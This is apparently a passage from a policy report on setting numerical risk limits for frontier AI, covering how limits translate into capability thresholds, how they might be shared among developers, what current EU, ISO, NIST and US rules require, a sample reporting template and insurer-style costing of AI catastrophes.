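AI developers rarely state how much risk they would accept. Ziosi and colleagues find that they usually set capability thresholds instead. When companies do give numbers, the numbers mostly describe the size of a harm, not its probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* gives the example of xAI, which defined catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework a score of 0 percent on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity.

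The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published recommendations on intolerable risk in 2025. They covered eight kinds of risk, from weapons of mass destruction to discrimination and economic disruption. The center argued for setting "good, not perfect" thresholds before the harm occurs, because adequate data might not be available until after a disaster. Its thresholds mostly describe capabilities and outcomes, so a regulator would still have to choose what probability to allow.

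Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has proposed that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. The physicist Max Tegmark has urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system before they build it. He follows the example of Arthur Compton, who reportedly decided that the first nuclear test could go ahead because the chance of igniting the atmosphere was under 3 in a million.

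Existing criteria give very different limits for the risk of extinction. An individual limit of 1 in a million a year would permit the same yearly chance that everyone dies, which averages about 8,000 deaths a year. Extending the Dutch line to 8 billion deaths would give a limit of 1 in 64 billion trillion a year, which no assessor could demonstrate. Nobody designed either rule for extinction, but the gap between them shows that how steeply the limit falls as deaths rise matters more than anything else when the possible harm is that large.

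Current estimates are also far above most of these numbers. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave a 0.3 percent chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2030. That is a little under 1 in 1,000 a year, tens of thousands of times Russell's limit, though his limit is for extinction, which is a narrower event. A regulator that adopted such a limit and accepted the experts' estimate would have to stop the development of advanced AI, though developers would presumably dispute the estimate.

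### Using risk limits to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguish two uses of a risk limit. A company can compare its risk estimate for a model directly with the limit before deciding whether to release it. Or someone can use the limit beforehand to set a capability threshold, and the company then only has to test capabilities.

The attacks on manufacturers from an earlier section show how the indirect use would work. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most $10 million a year to the expected damage. The risk model estimates that AI adds $9 million a year if it can solve the second of five benchmark tasks and $26 million if it can also solve the third. The threshold would then be the third task, and any AI model that solves it would need safeguards that bring the added damage back within the limit.

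Koessler and colleagues recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds set with the help of risk limits, because capability tests are much less uncertain than risk estimates. They see several advantages in having a risk limit. Regulators can express cyber and biological risks in the same units and treat them equally strictly, which is hard to do with capability thresholds alone. A company that has accepted a limit in advance can't decide afterwards that whatever risk its model poses is acceptable. Developers also remain free to find cheaper or better safeguards, since the limit doesn't prescribe any.

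Koessler and colleagues argue against letting a risk limit determine decisions directly, mainly because AI risk estimates are too unreliable. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes low estimates easy to defend. They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps of a scenario, so that no single assessor can steer the total. They would still let a limit inform decisions. Exceeding it might oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run further tests.

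This is sensible, but deriving a threshold from a limit still relies on the unreliable estimate. The estimate comes earlier, when a regulator can make it once for everyone and publish the reasoning. The regulator would also have to recalculate the threshold whenever attackers or defences change.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes closest to carrying out the proposal. It translates companies' cyber thresholds into expected damage and proposes that enhanced safeguards apply once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at least some of the time. In 2026, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The paper justifies the threshold on the grounds that no earlier model had completed the attack, rather than deriving it from a risk limit, so the threshold would stand even if the damage figures changed. For biological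 weapons, the evidence was too thin to set a number.

### Sharing one limit among developers

Society's exposure depends on all AI systems together, so a limit for each company has to come from a limit on the total. Suppose a regulator decides that the yearly probability of an AI-enabled attack with at least 1,000 deaths should not exceed 1 in 10,000. Ten developers each have four scenarios that could lead to such an attack. Equal shares would be:

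0.0001 / (10 × 4) = 0.0000025, or 2.5 in a million a year

This division is safe even if the scenarios are linked, because adding their probabilities can't understate the total.

But limits per scenario give companies a reason to redefine their scenarios. A developer that split one of its four scenarios into two would have five limits instead of four, which would raise its total allowance by a quarter. American regulators of rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Koessler and colleagues report that the regulators replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, to simplify licensing. An AI regulator could similarly give each developer a total of 10 in a million to divide among its scenarios as it chooses. Part of that total should stay unassigned, to cover scenarios nobody has listed.

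If an eleventh developer enters the market, the share for each scenario falls to 2.3 in a million. A company that was exactly at its limit would then exceed it without changing anything. The regulator could hold back a fifth of the total for newcomers, which would reduce the original shares to 2 in a million. Equal shares are also questionable when one company has a thousand times as many users as another. Shares based on use would be fairer to large companies, but would leave small ones with almost no allowance for a model that is just as dangerous if someone steals it.

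TU Delft shows that the Dutch line for a single site is consistent with dividing a national limit among 1,000 sites. The national rule takes the expected number of deaths a year, adds three standard deviations, and requires the result to be no more than 3. Under this rule, C for each site is inversely proportional to the number of sites. However, the calculation treats the sites as independent, which is reasonable for chemical plants in different towns but not for AI models that the same jailbreak might defeat.

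The choice of statistic matters here too. Suppose the estimate for one scenario has the same skewed shape as the reactor estimate in the first section, with a mean of 2.7 in a million a year and a 95th percentile of 10 in a million. If the scenario's share is 2.5 in a million, the mean is slightly over the share and the 95th percentile is four times the share.

Means are easier to apportion because the mean of a total is the sum of the means. Percentiles don't add up this way. If all 40 scenarios had this distribution and their errors were unrelated, adding the 95th percentiles would give 4 in 10,000, but the 95th percentile of the total would be only about 2 in 10,000. A regulator could therefore limit the mean for each company and, as a margin of safety, an upper percentile for the total. Only the regulator could check the total, since that requires every company's estimates.

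### Added risk and the baseline

For harms that already exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, meaning the increase due to AI. They would state the limit as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. Loss of control can't happen without AI, so its marginal risk and total risk are the same.

But they point out that it's unclear whether to measure the increase from a world without AI or from the present world, with every competitor's models in it. The second baseline can make a large risk look small. Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack is 20 in a million without AI and 100 in a million with ten similar public models. If any one model disappeared, its users would switch to another, and the risk might fall only to 99 in a million. Each developer could truthfully say that its own model adds 1 in a million, and those increases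 would total 10 in a million, although AI has added 80 in a million.

A baseline fixed at a past date would prevent this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes an example from OpenAI's framework, which measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021. But a company might then have to withhold a model whose release would hardly change anything, because its competitors' models had already added all the risk the limit allows. An industry-wide limit has this consequence unless the regulator can also make competitors withdraw their models.

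### Benefits and openly released models

AI also helps people find software flaws and detect fraud, so developers could reasonably ask for these benefits to be subtracted from a model's estimated harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not subtract them. It estimates that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to expected cyber damage. About 73 percent of this comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defensive AI may help most. If defences cancelled three quarters of the added damage from common crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion, and if they cancelled all of it, $18 billion would remain.

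All of these figures are far above the $1 billion the paper uses as a reference. But that amount comes from legal definitions of a single catastrophic incident, whereas the estimates are annual totals made up mostly of small crimes. Many of the estimates' inputs are the researchers' own assumptions.

If an AI system prevents some of the same kind of harm that it causes, the harm prevented can be subtracted from the harm caused. Giving it credit for unrelated benefits, such as new medicines, requires a value judgement, and a company that made this judgement for each release could justify almost any risk. Koessler and colleagues would consider benefits when setting the limit but not when applying it. Shipping regulators have done something similar by calculating aviation's benefit per death, measured by company revenue, and applying that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's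 benefits because much of the value of a scientific discovery never reaches the company that made it possible.

Openly released models are hard to fit into a yearly risk allowance. Anyone can copy them and remove their safeguards, and because the developer can't withdraw them, they would keep using up part of the total allowance every year, even if the developer went out of business. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adjusts for the type of access with a multiplier, set at 1 for public access through a company's servers, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open release. On its central assumptions, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5 percent of the public level to bring the added damage down to $1 billion. Only use inside the company clearly achieved this, although well-audited restrictions on access might. The multipliers aren't yet based on measurements, but it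 is hard to dispute that wider access increases risk.

### Prohibiting some outcomes or pricing all of them

Some people think a standard should not allow certain risks at all. Jackson and colleagues trace this view to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing their risks. HSE also accepts that some consequences are too extreme to tolerate "however small the likelihood". Another argument for this view is that the people who would die in a catastrophe have not agreed to the risk, and many of them would get little of the benefit.

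The opposite view is that every risk can be priced. A regulator could charge companies for the expected harm they cause, and they would release a model only if it was worth more than the charge. This treats small and large harms consistently and avoids banning a very useful system over a tiny risk. A yearly chance of 1 in a million of killing 100 million people means 100 expected deaths a year, which would cost £100 million at HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death. A leading AI company could easily afford that. If the catastrophe happened, however, the company could not compensate anyone on that scale, and the charge would be far too low if the risk had been underestimated by a factor of a thousand.

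Pricing therefore suits frequent, limited harms such as fraud, for which insurers can check their estimates against claims. The case for prohibition is stronger for catastrophes, but a ban on an outcome can't be enforced in advance because no system has a zero probability of causing it. The weapons treaties avoid this problem by banning acts that inspectors can look for, such as making or stockpiling a weapon. An AI rule could prohibit the open release of any model that a specified test shows can help make a biological weapon. Applying the rule wouldn't require estimating a probability, though someone would still have to judge which abilities are dangerous enough to include.

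### Who may set the number

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is tolerable, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave that decision to democratic deliberation. There is a precedent in British industrial safety. HSE published its first account of tolerable risk in 1988 on the recommendation of Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a nuclear power station. HSE held that the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how they were controlled. The Canvey Island figure came from risks that Parliament had discussed and ministers had accepted.

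Public opinion is hard to turn into a probability. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unsafe development of AI, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development. The answers show strong caution, but a regulator couldn't tell from them whether the respondents would regard a risk of 1 in a million as proof of safety.

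Engineers have also tried to infer tolerance from behaviour. TU Delft reports that people accept a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 100 from mountain climbing but only 1 in a million from a nearby factory, because they choose to climb but gain nothing directly from the factory. For anyone who would be harmed by other people's use of AI, the risk is more like the factory's. But the public doesn't always judge risk by the probability of death. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in 1993, Britain introduced licences for adventure activities even though HSE considered the historical risk low.

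A national regulator would have democratic authority only in its own country, but an AI-enabled epidemic could kill people anywhere. Ideally, an international agreement would set the limit for catastrophes, and it would also have to settle each country's share. A standards committee has a weaker claim to choose the number, particularly if many of its members work for AI companies. It is better placed to specify the harm and period the limit covers, the baseline, and the statistic to compare with the limit. Governments could then set the probability, much as IEC 61508 leaves the acceptable failure rate to others.

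## What current rules require and what a standard for AI risk estimates would specify

A risk limit only works if everyone estimates risk in the same way. The main AI rules in force in December 2026 don't require a numerical probability of harm, and they mostly let developers choose how to estimate risk.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale risks that come from those models' advanced capabilities. Developers can choose to comply by signing the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* covers these risks, and the experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies.

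Signatories to the Code must identify a model's systemic risks, develop scenarios for each, model how the harm could come about, and then estimate "the probability and severity of harm". The estimate can be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, in a format such as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution. The Code's examples are a rating such as "moderate", a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a matrix with percentages and amounts in euros. A developer can therefore report a probability as "unlikely" without giving a number.

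To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories define tiers for it. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, which makes them a kind of capability threshold, though signatories may add risk estimates to them. At least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached. Signatories must use tiers for the four risks the Code names, which include loss of control and help with cyberattacks. For other risks, they can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. They must also leave a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model, tests that missed some of its abilities, and safeguards that attackers might get past.

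These decisions are hard to check without numbers. If a company estimates a risk at 2 in a million and accepts up to 10 in a million, a regulator can see that the margin is fivefold. If the estimate is "unlikely", nobody can tell how large the margin is. Signatories must also judge whether the overall systemic risk is acceptable, but they cannot add one "moderate" risk to another.

Under the Code, companies also estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 30 percent chance by June and an 80 percent chance by December, and companies may use aggregate forecasts made with other developers. Regulators could check these forecasts within months and learn which companies predict capabilities well, although those companies may not be good at predicting harm.

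Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The European draft standard

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Europe's standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the law. The first AI standard to be listed, in October 2026, was about quality management (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026).

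CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, requires providers to identify hazards, estimate the risks, and set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but it doesn't set acceptable levels itself. It defines risk as the combination of probability and severity, with a note that severity need not be a number. The clause on estimation takes up about two of the draft's 71 pages. According to the draft, other standards can require specific methods for particular AI systems, which leaves room for a separate standard on estimation.

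National standards bodies began their review in May 2026. The German body took public comments until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and publication is planned for 30 March 2027. The AI Act, which the EU amended in 2026, will not take full effect until 2028, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

### Two meanings of "state of the art"

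The Code requires methods of risk modelling and estimation that are at least "state of the art". *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) says this refers to the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology". In the draft standard, *AI Risk Management*, the same phrase means currently accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include experimental research. SaferAI's simulations of cyberattacks might therefore be state of the art under the Code but probably not under the draft standard.

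Eder and colleagues find that neither the AI Act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods qualify, how to settle competing claims, or when to update the decision. They argue that companies' practice alone should not determine which methods qualify, because scholars, civil society and independent experts also advance the field. They propose three criteria based on EU legal precedent: a method should be technically feasible, impose a burden proportionate to its effectiveness, and be open to outside scrutiny. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, would formally assess methods with help from a scientific panel.

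SaferAI's cyber models do fairly well on these criteria. The method is feasible, since SaferAI has used it. A human panel needs up to a month of part-time work for each model, which looks affordable for a company that spends billions on AI. Outsiders can check the calculations and the reasoning, but nobody has shown that the results match actual losses. Until the AI Office decides, developers can argue that either such a simulation or a one-word rating is state of the art.

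### International and American rules

The two international standards on AI risk date from 2023. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance and contains no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to assess the realistic likelihood of its AI risks, where applicable, but the company can choose the method and state the likelihood in words rather than as a number.

The American standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in the same year. Organisations following the framework document the likelihood and size of each impact, using evidence such as incident reports and past uses of similar systems. They also record which risks they can't measure. NIST doesn't prescribe an estimation method or a level of acceptable risk.

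California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and assess whether their models could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law sets no minimum probability. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

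| Rule | Status | Does it require a probability? | Does it say how to obtain one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | Yes, but words are enough | No, only that methods be state of the art |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Probability is part of the risk that providers estimate | Short clause on estimation |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance | No | General advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, with certification | Likelihood where applicable, in words or numbers | No |
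| NIST framework | Voluntary | Likelihood, in words or numbers | Suggests kinds of evidence |
| SB 53 | Law in force | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | No | No |

Companies can thus follow all of these rules and still produce estimates that nobody can compare. A standard for estimation would need to cover about ten matters, and a committee could settle some of them now.

### Defining the system, the harm and the scenarios

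An estimate has to apply to a defined system. The Code covers AI models, though developers must consider the software and computing resources that people will foreseeably use with them. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools and interface. A standard could already require a record of the model version, its tools, how much computing it can use on a task, who has access, and which safeguards are on. It could also copy the Code's requirement to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. A standard can't yet list every use of a general-purpose model or reliably account for better tools that people build after the model's release.

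The harm unit and the period are conventions, so a committee could fix them immediately. The standard should require separate figures for deaths and financial losses, because conversions between them vary. SB 53's limits of 50 people and $1 billion in effect equate one person killed or seriously injured with $20 million, while the AI risk studies described earlier valued a death at between $100,000 and $10 million. The standard should also distinguish the harm from one incident from the total for a year. One year is a sensible default period, but openly released models should have a second figure because they stay in circulation for longer.

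Harm to people's rights has no such unit. Under prEN 18228, reading someone's private information without consent is a harm even if the person loses nothing by it. Assessors could count such cases, but they have no agreed way to compare a thousand of them with one death. For now, a standard could only require assessors to report these cases on a separate line.

The Code requires an "appropriate" number of scenarios. For cyberattacks, a standard could set a minimum list, perhaps starting from the nine kinds that SaferAI modelled. Jackson and colleagues also suggest shared components. For example, every developer could use the same model of how attackers enter a company's network and change only the probabilities. This would make results easier to compare, but an error in a shared component would affect every estimate that uses it.

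No comparable catalogue exists for biological attacks, harmful manipulation or loss of control. A standard could still require developers to search systematically for hazards in these areas and to list the scenarios they left out, with reasons. It could also require them to state whether the total is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues consider methods for determining this a research priority.

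### Evidence, expert judgement and arithmetic

Risk modellers get their inputs from experiments, historical records and experts. A standard could turn these sources into grades of evidence:

| Grade | Evidence for an input |
|---|---|
| A | Frequencies observed in real use |
| B | A controlled trial of the same step |
| C | A test score that experts have translated into a probability |
| D | Expert judgement alone |

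A reader could then see at once whether a precise-looking total depended on an input labeled D. A committee could agree on such labels fairly quickly, but nobody knows how much wider the range should be for a D than for a B.

Better reporting of test results would help straight away. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues complained that there is no standard template, which makes results hard to compare across companies. The Code requires developers to explain how they ran and scored each test, and to include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples may reveal a badly designed test, but are too few to estimate reliably how often a model fails. Even if all five were harmless, the true failure rate could be as high as 45 percent at 95 percent confidence.

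For expert estimates, a standard could fix the wording of the question, the size of the panel and the pooling rule before anyone answers, and require assessors to keep every individual estimate. The standard should not yet accept simulated experts as the only source for an important input. Jackson and colleagues cite AutoElicit, a method in which language models supply starting distributions for a statistical model and human experts can add knowledge in ordinary language. Its developers tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, where the variables are much clearer than in AI risk. Jackson and colleagues also cite a study which found that models gave inconsistent answers and favoured well-documented contexts.

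A standard could already adopt the default described earlier, which assumes that safeguards fail together unless evidence shows otherwise, because it needs no new data. A table of typical shared-failure rates for AI safeguards, like the tables engineers use for industrial equipment, would need years of test results.

Assessors should report the mean, median, and 5th and 95th percentiles for both the result and the baseline. They should also name the inputs that affect the result most and state what the estimate is for, because an estimate good enough to rank safeguards may be too rough to compare with a limit. A standard should not reward detail for its own sake. Workshop participants warned that when data are sparse, a more detailed model can look more accurate while depending heavily on weak assumptions. Reporting percentiles doesn't show that a range is well calibrated, and no standard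 can guarantee that yet.

### When to revise an estimate

The Code requires a developer to update the report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The developer must also update a report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example after a near miss, a change in the model's abilities or the arrival of better tests. If the developer changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version.

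The workshop participants didn't agree on how often to update estimates, but generally thought new evidence should trigger updates, rather than a fixed schedule alone. The log of assumptions they wanted would help show when an estimate is out of date. The Code similarly requires developers to say in advance what would invalidate their reasons for accepting a risk.

A standard could set a numerical trigger by requiring a new estimate whenever an input falls outside its stated range. In the example of attacks on manufacturers, the range for the number of criminal groups was 15 to 75. If the police counted 90, the developer would have to recalculate. It is much less clear how much of the old evidence still applies after a model changes.

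### Who builds, reviews and sees a risk model

Jackson and colleagues' workshop brought together 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The resulting September 2026 paper has authors from SaferAI, CARMA and the Berkeley centre, which have all developed their own methods. The workshop is therefore better evidence of what people in the field find difficult than of whether AI risk modelling works.

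Some participants thought that AI developers should have to produce at least a baseline risk model, which outside evaluators could then check, challenge or extend with independent information. Developers know their systems best, but they also benefit from low estimates. The participants wanted independent reviewers and said that an organisation should not audit a company to which it also sells services. The paper also suggests studying random assignment of reviewers, which would stop developers from choosing the most lenient one, provided there were enough qualified reviewers.

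The Code already requires some separation of duties inside companies. Signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. One accepted arrangement gives risk assessment to an executive who doesn't run research or product development. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, includes a checklist for assigning these duties.

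A standard could adopt rules on independence now, and could require a reviewer to check an estimate against every clause, as in nuclear PRA. It would be harder to define when a reviewer should reject an estimate whose method is sound but whose inputs are mostly guesses.

Participants favoured several tiers of disclosure. The public would see the main findings, while trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and parameters. Participants thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact values, which can be more sensitive and may not apply elsewhere. The Code already has two tiers, since the AI Office receives the full report and companies publish summaries where necessary. For ordinary cybercrime, a standard could specify which parts belong in each tier. But for biological weapons, even the list of steps might help an attacker, so a committee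 would need advice from security agencies.

Some participants also wanted a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who disclose a risk in good faith before anyone has fixed it. Without one, a company that described how its model could help shut down a hospital might see that report used against it in court. Signatories of the Code recognise that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't clearly cover a warning before any incident. The protection should apply only to the disclosure, because also excusing a company for leaving the danger in place would encourage delay. Legislators would have to create the safe harbour, since a standards committee can't change liability law.

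The participants increasingly agree that the field needs several risk models in parallel. This creates a problem for a standard, because someone must decide which result counts. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million per year and three models give 0.4, 0.8 and 3 in a million. Their median is within the limit, but their mean of 1.4 in a million is not. A committee could choose a rule, but it has no record of accuracy to base the choice on.

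The participants also discussed an AI panel like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which combines the results of many independent climate models. But they noted that the IPCC's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of projections. An AI panel would face pressure from governments and some very rich companies.

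### A reporting template

A short form could cover most of these points. This one uses the earlier example of criminals who extort manufacturers by halting production, and all its entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Comparison with a limit of $100 million a year |
| System | Version 2.1 with web access and code tools, open to the public, safeguards on |
| Harm and period | Victims' financial losses over 12 months, with deaths reported separately |
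| Scenario | Criminal groups halt production at mid-sized manufacturers |
| Left out | Sabotage by states, because another report covers it |
| Baseline | Mean of $11 million a year without AI |
| Inputs and evidence | 35 groups (D), 10 attempts each (A), success probability 0.045 (C), $4 million per success (A) |
| Expert panel | Two separate groups of six, arithmetic mean, rule fixed in advance |
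| Dependence | Attack steps estimated for the same level of AI ability. If groups and attempts rise together, the mean is about $70 million |
| Result with AI | Mean $63 million, median $50 million, 5th to 95th percentile $16–150 million |
| Most important input | Damage per success. At $11 million, the mean would be $173 million |
| Type of estimate | Central for this scenario, lower bound for all AI-enabled crime |
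| Reviewer's objection | The panel had little evidence on the number of groups |
| Update if | Police count more than 75 groups, or the model solves a harder benchmark task |
| Disclosure | Structure and result public, all inputs to the regulator |

The mean is below the limit, but on these figures there is roughly a 15 percent chance that the true average is above it. Anyone who thought the number of groups was too low could replace it and recalculate. The form would take more work for loss of control, where assessors would have to grade nearly every input D.

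### Costing AI disasters as insurers cost terrorism

Estimates of damage could also come from insurers, a source that AI researchers rarely use. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government ask insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical AI catastrophes. The idea comes from an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism.

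After the attacks of September 2001, Congress set up a programme under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has collected data from insurers in an annual "data call", in which they estimate what a described attack would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury specifies the coordinates of the crash and assumes that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business and disability claims, and calculate how much they and the government would each pay.

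Insurers have had to take part since 2017, unless they earn less than $10 million from the relevant kinds of cover. At least 90 percent of the relevant insurers respond. More than 700 companies may have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023. The terrorism programme spends only $4 million to $7 million a year. Modelled losses in one case, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

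For AI, the Treasury might describe an attack in which AI agents stop payments at 20 banks for three days. Insurers have never seen such an attack, but they know what similar interruptions cost. Carpenter and colleagues argue that much of the damage from an AI disaster would resemble damage that insurers already estimate for other causes. Writing the scenarios would also help officials think of countermeasures, even if the loss estimates were rough.

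The main limitation of this exercise is that, of the three parts of risk Kaplan and Garrick describe, it covers the scenario, which the government chooses, and the damage, which insurers estimate, but not the likelihood. If insurers put the cost of the bank attack at $30 billion and its probability is 1 in 500 a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year. If the probability is 1 in 50,000, the expected loss is $600,000. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting to direct attention away from the least plausible catastrophes, but it can't do so when the government chooses the scenario and insurers only calculate its cost.

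Insurers also look mainly at losses that their policies cover, so they would miss much of the harm from an epidemic. Their models might not be able to handle a disaster in several countries at once. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than most terrorist attacks and could set off others. EconoFact, a publication that explains economic policy, reports that insurers often doubt their ability to cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data on incidents. This matters less for this exercise than for selling insurance, because an insurer can estimate the cost of a bank closure without knowing how often AI will cause one. The results could replace guesses about damage in a PRA, while expert panels continued to estimate the probabilities.

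### Whether to standardise now

Standards usually record an existing consensus. Ziosi and colleagues compiled their list of open problems because there is still no consensus on how to manage frontier AI risks. If a committee chose a method now, companies would train staff and buy software for it, which would give them a reason to resist a better one.

Haste can also leave known faults in a standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their AI standards by skipping the formal vote on drafts that get a positive result at the enquiry stage. Any comments from the enquiry then have to wait for the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. That delay may be tolerable for a record-keeping rule, but a wrong pooling rule could lead regulators to approve dangerous systems before it is corrected.

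Companies may also bias their estimates if they are rewarded for favourable numbers. The manufacturers example multiplies six inputs: the number of groups, attempts per group, three probabilities of success and the damage. A company that lowered each input by 20 percent would reduce its estimate from $63 million to about $16.5 million. Each change might look reasonable, given how uncertain the inputs are, so a reviewer would have trouble proving that the company had done anything wrong.

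The argument for acting now is that methods improve when people have to use them. Nuclear power is the best example. In 1988 the US regulator asked every plant operator to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and nearly all of them responded with some form of PRA. The quality of these assessments varied, which showed what the 2002 standard had to fix. Carpenter and colleagues make a similar point about terrorism, which many people considered uninsurable in 2001. The annual exercise has become more sophisticated with repetition.

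Neither example is conclusive. Nuclear analysts in 1988 had a method that reviewers had already judged sound, and years of data on pumps and valves. The market for terrorism insurance grew partly because the government promised to share the losses. But a voluntary approach hasn't produced much for AI either. CARMA's workbook has been available since 2024, but there is no public example of a completed assessment, and companies still mostly describe catastrophic risks in words. A legal requirement would at least give companies a reason to pay for risk modelling.

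Both sides have a point, but their arguments apply to different requirements. Companies have the most reason to understate risk when they need a low estimate to release a product. For the first few years, a regulator could instead require companies to submit estimates in a common format without setting a pass mark. Companies would still want to look safe, but they would gain less from choosing inputs that lower their estimates. The regulator could also have independent teams estimate the risk of the same systems, and find out how much they disagree before basing any decision on the estimates.

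Such a standard would fix the units, the period, the records and the rules on independence, and let assessors choose and explain their methods. It should also have an expiry date. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter suggested regular reviews, such as every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI changes a lot in two years, so emergency updates might be needed more often than they expected.

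It also matters who writes the standard. A technical choice, such as whether to use a mean or a median, can determine whether a system passes, and AI companies have more money than most critics to spend on committee work. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in late November for more openness in how standards bodies develop AI standards. For an estimation standard, this could mean publishing committee members' employers and the reasons for each numerical convention.

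A dangerous model could appear before a trial period ends. Until then, developers and regulators would have to keep relying on capability thresholds, and they should not relax those thresholds because of an estimate that has no pass mark.
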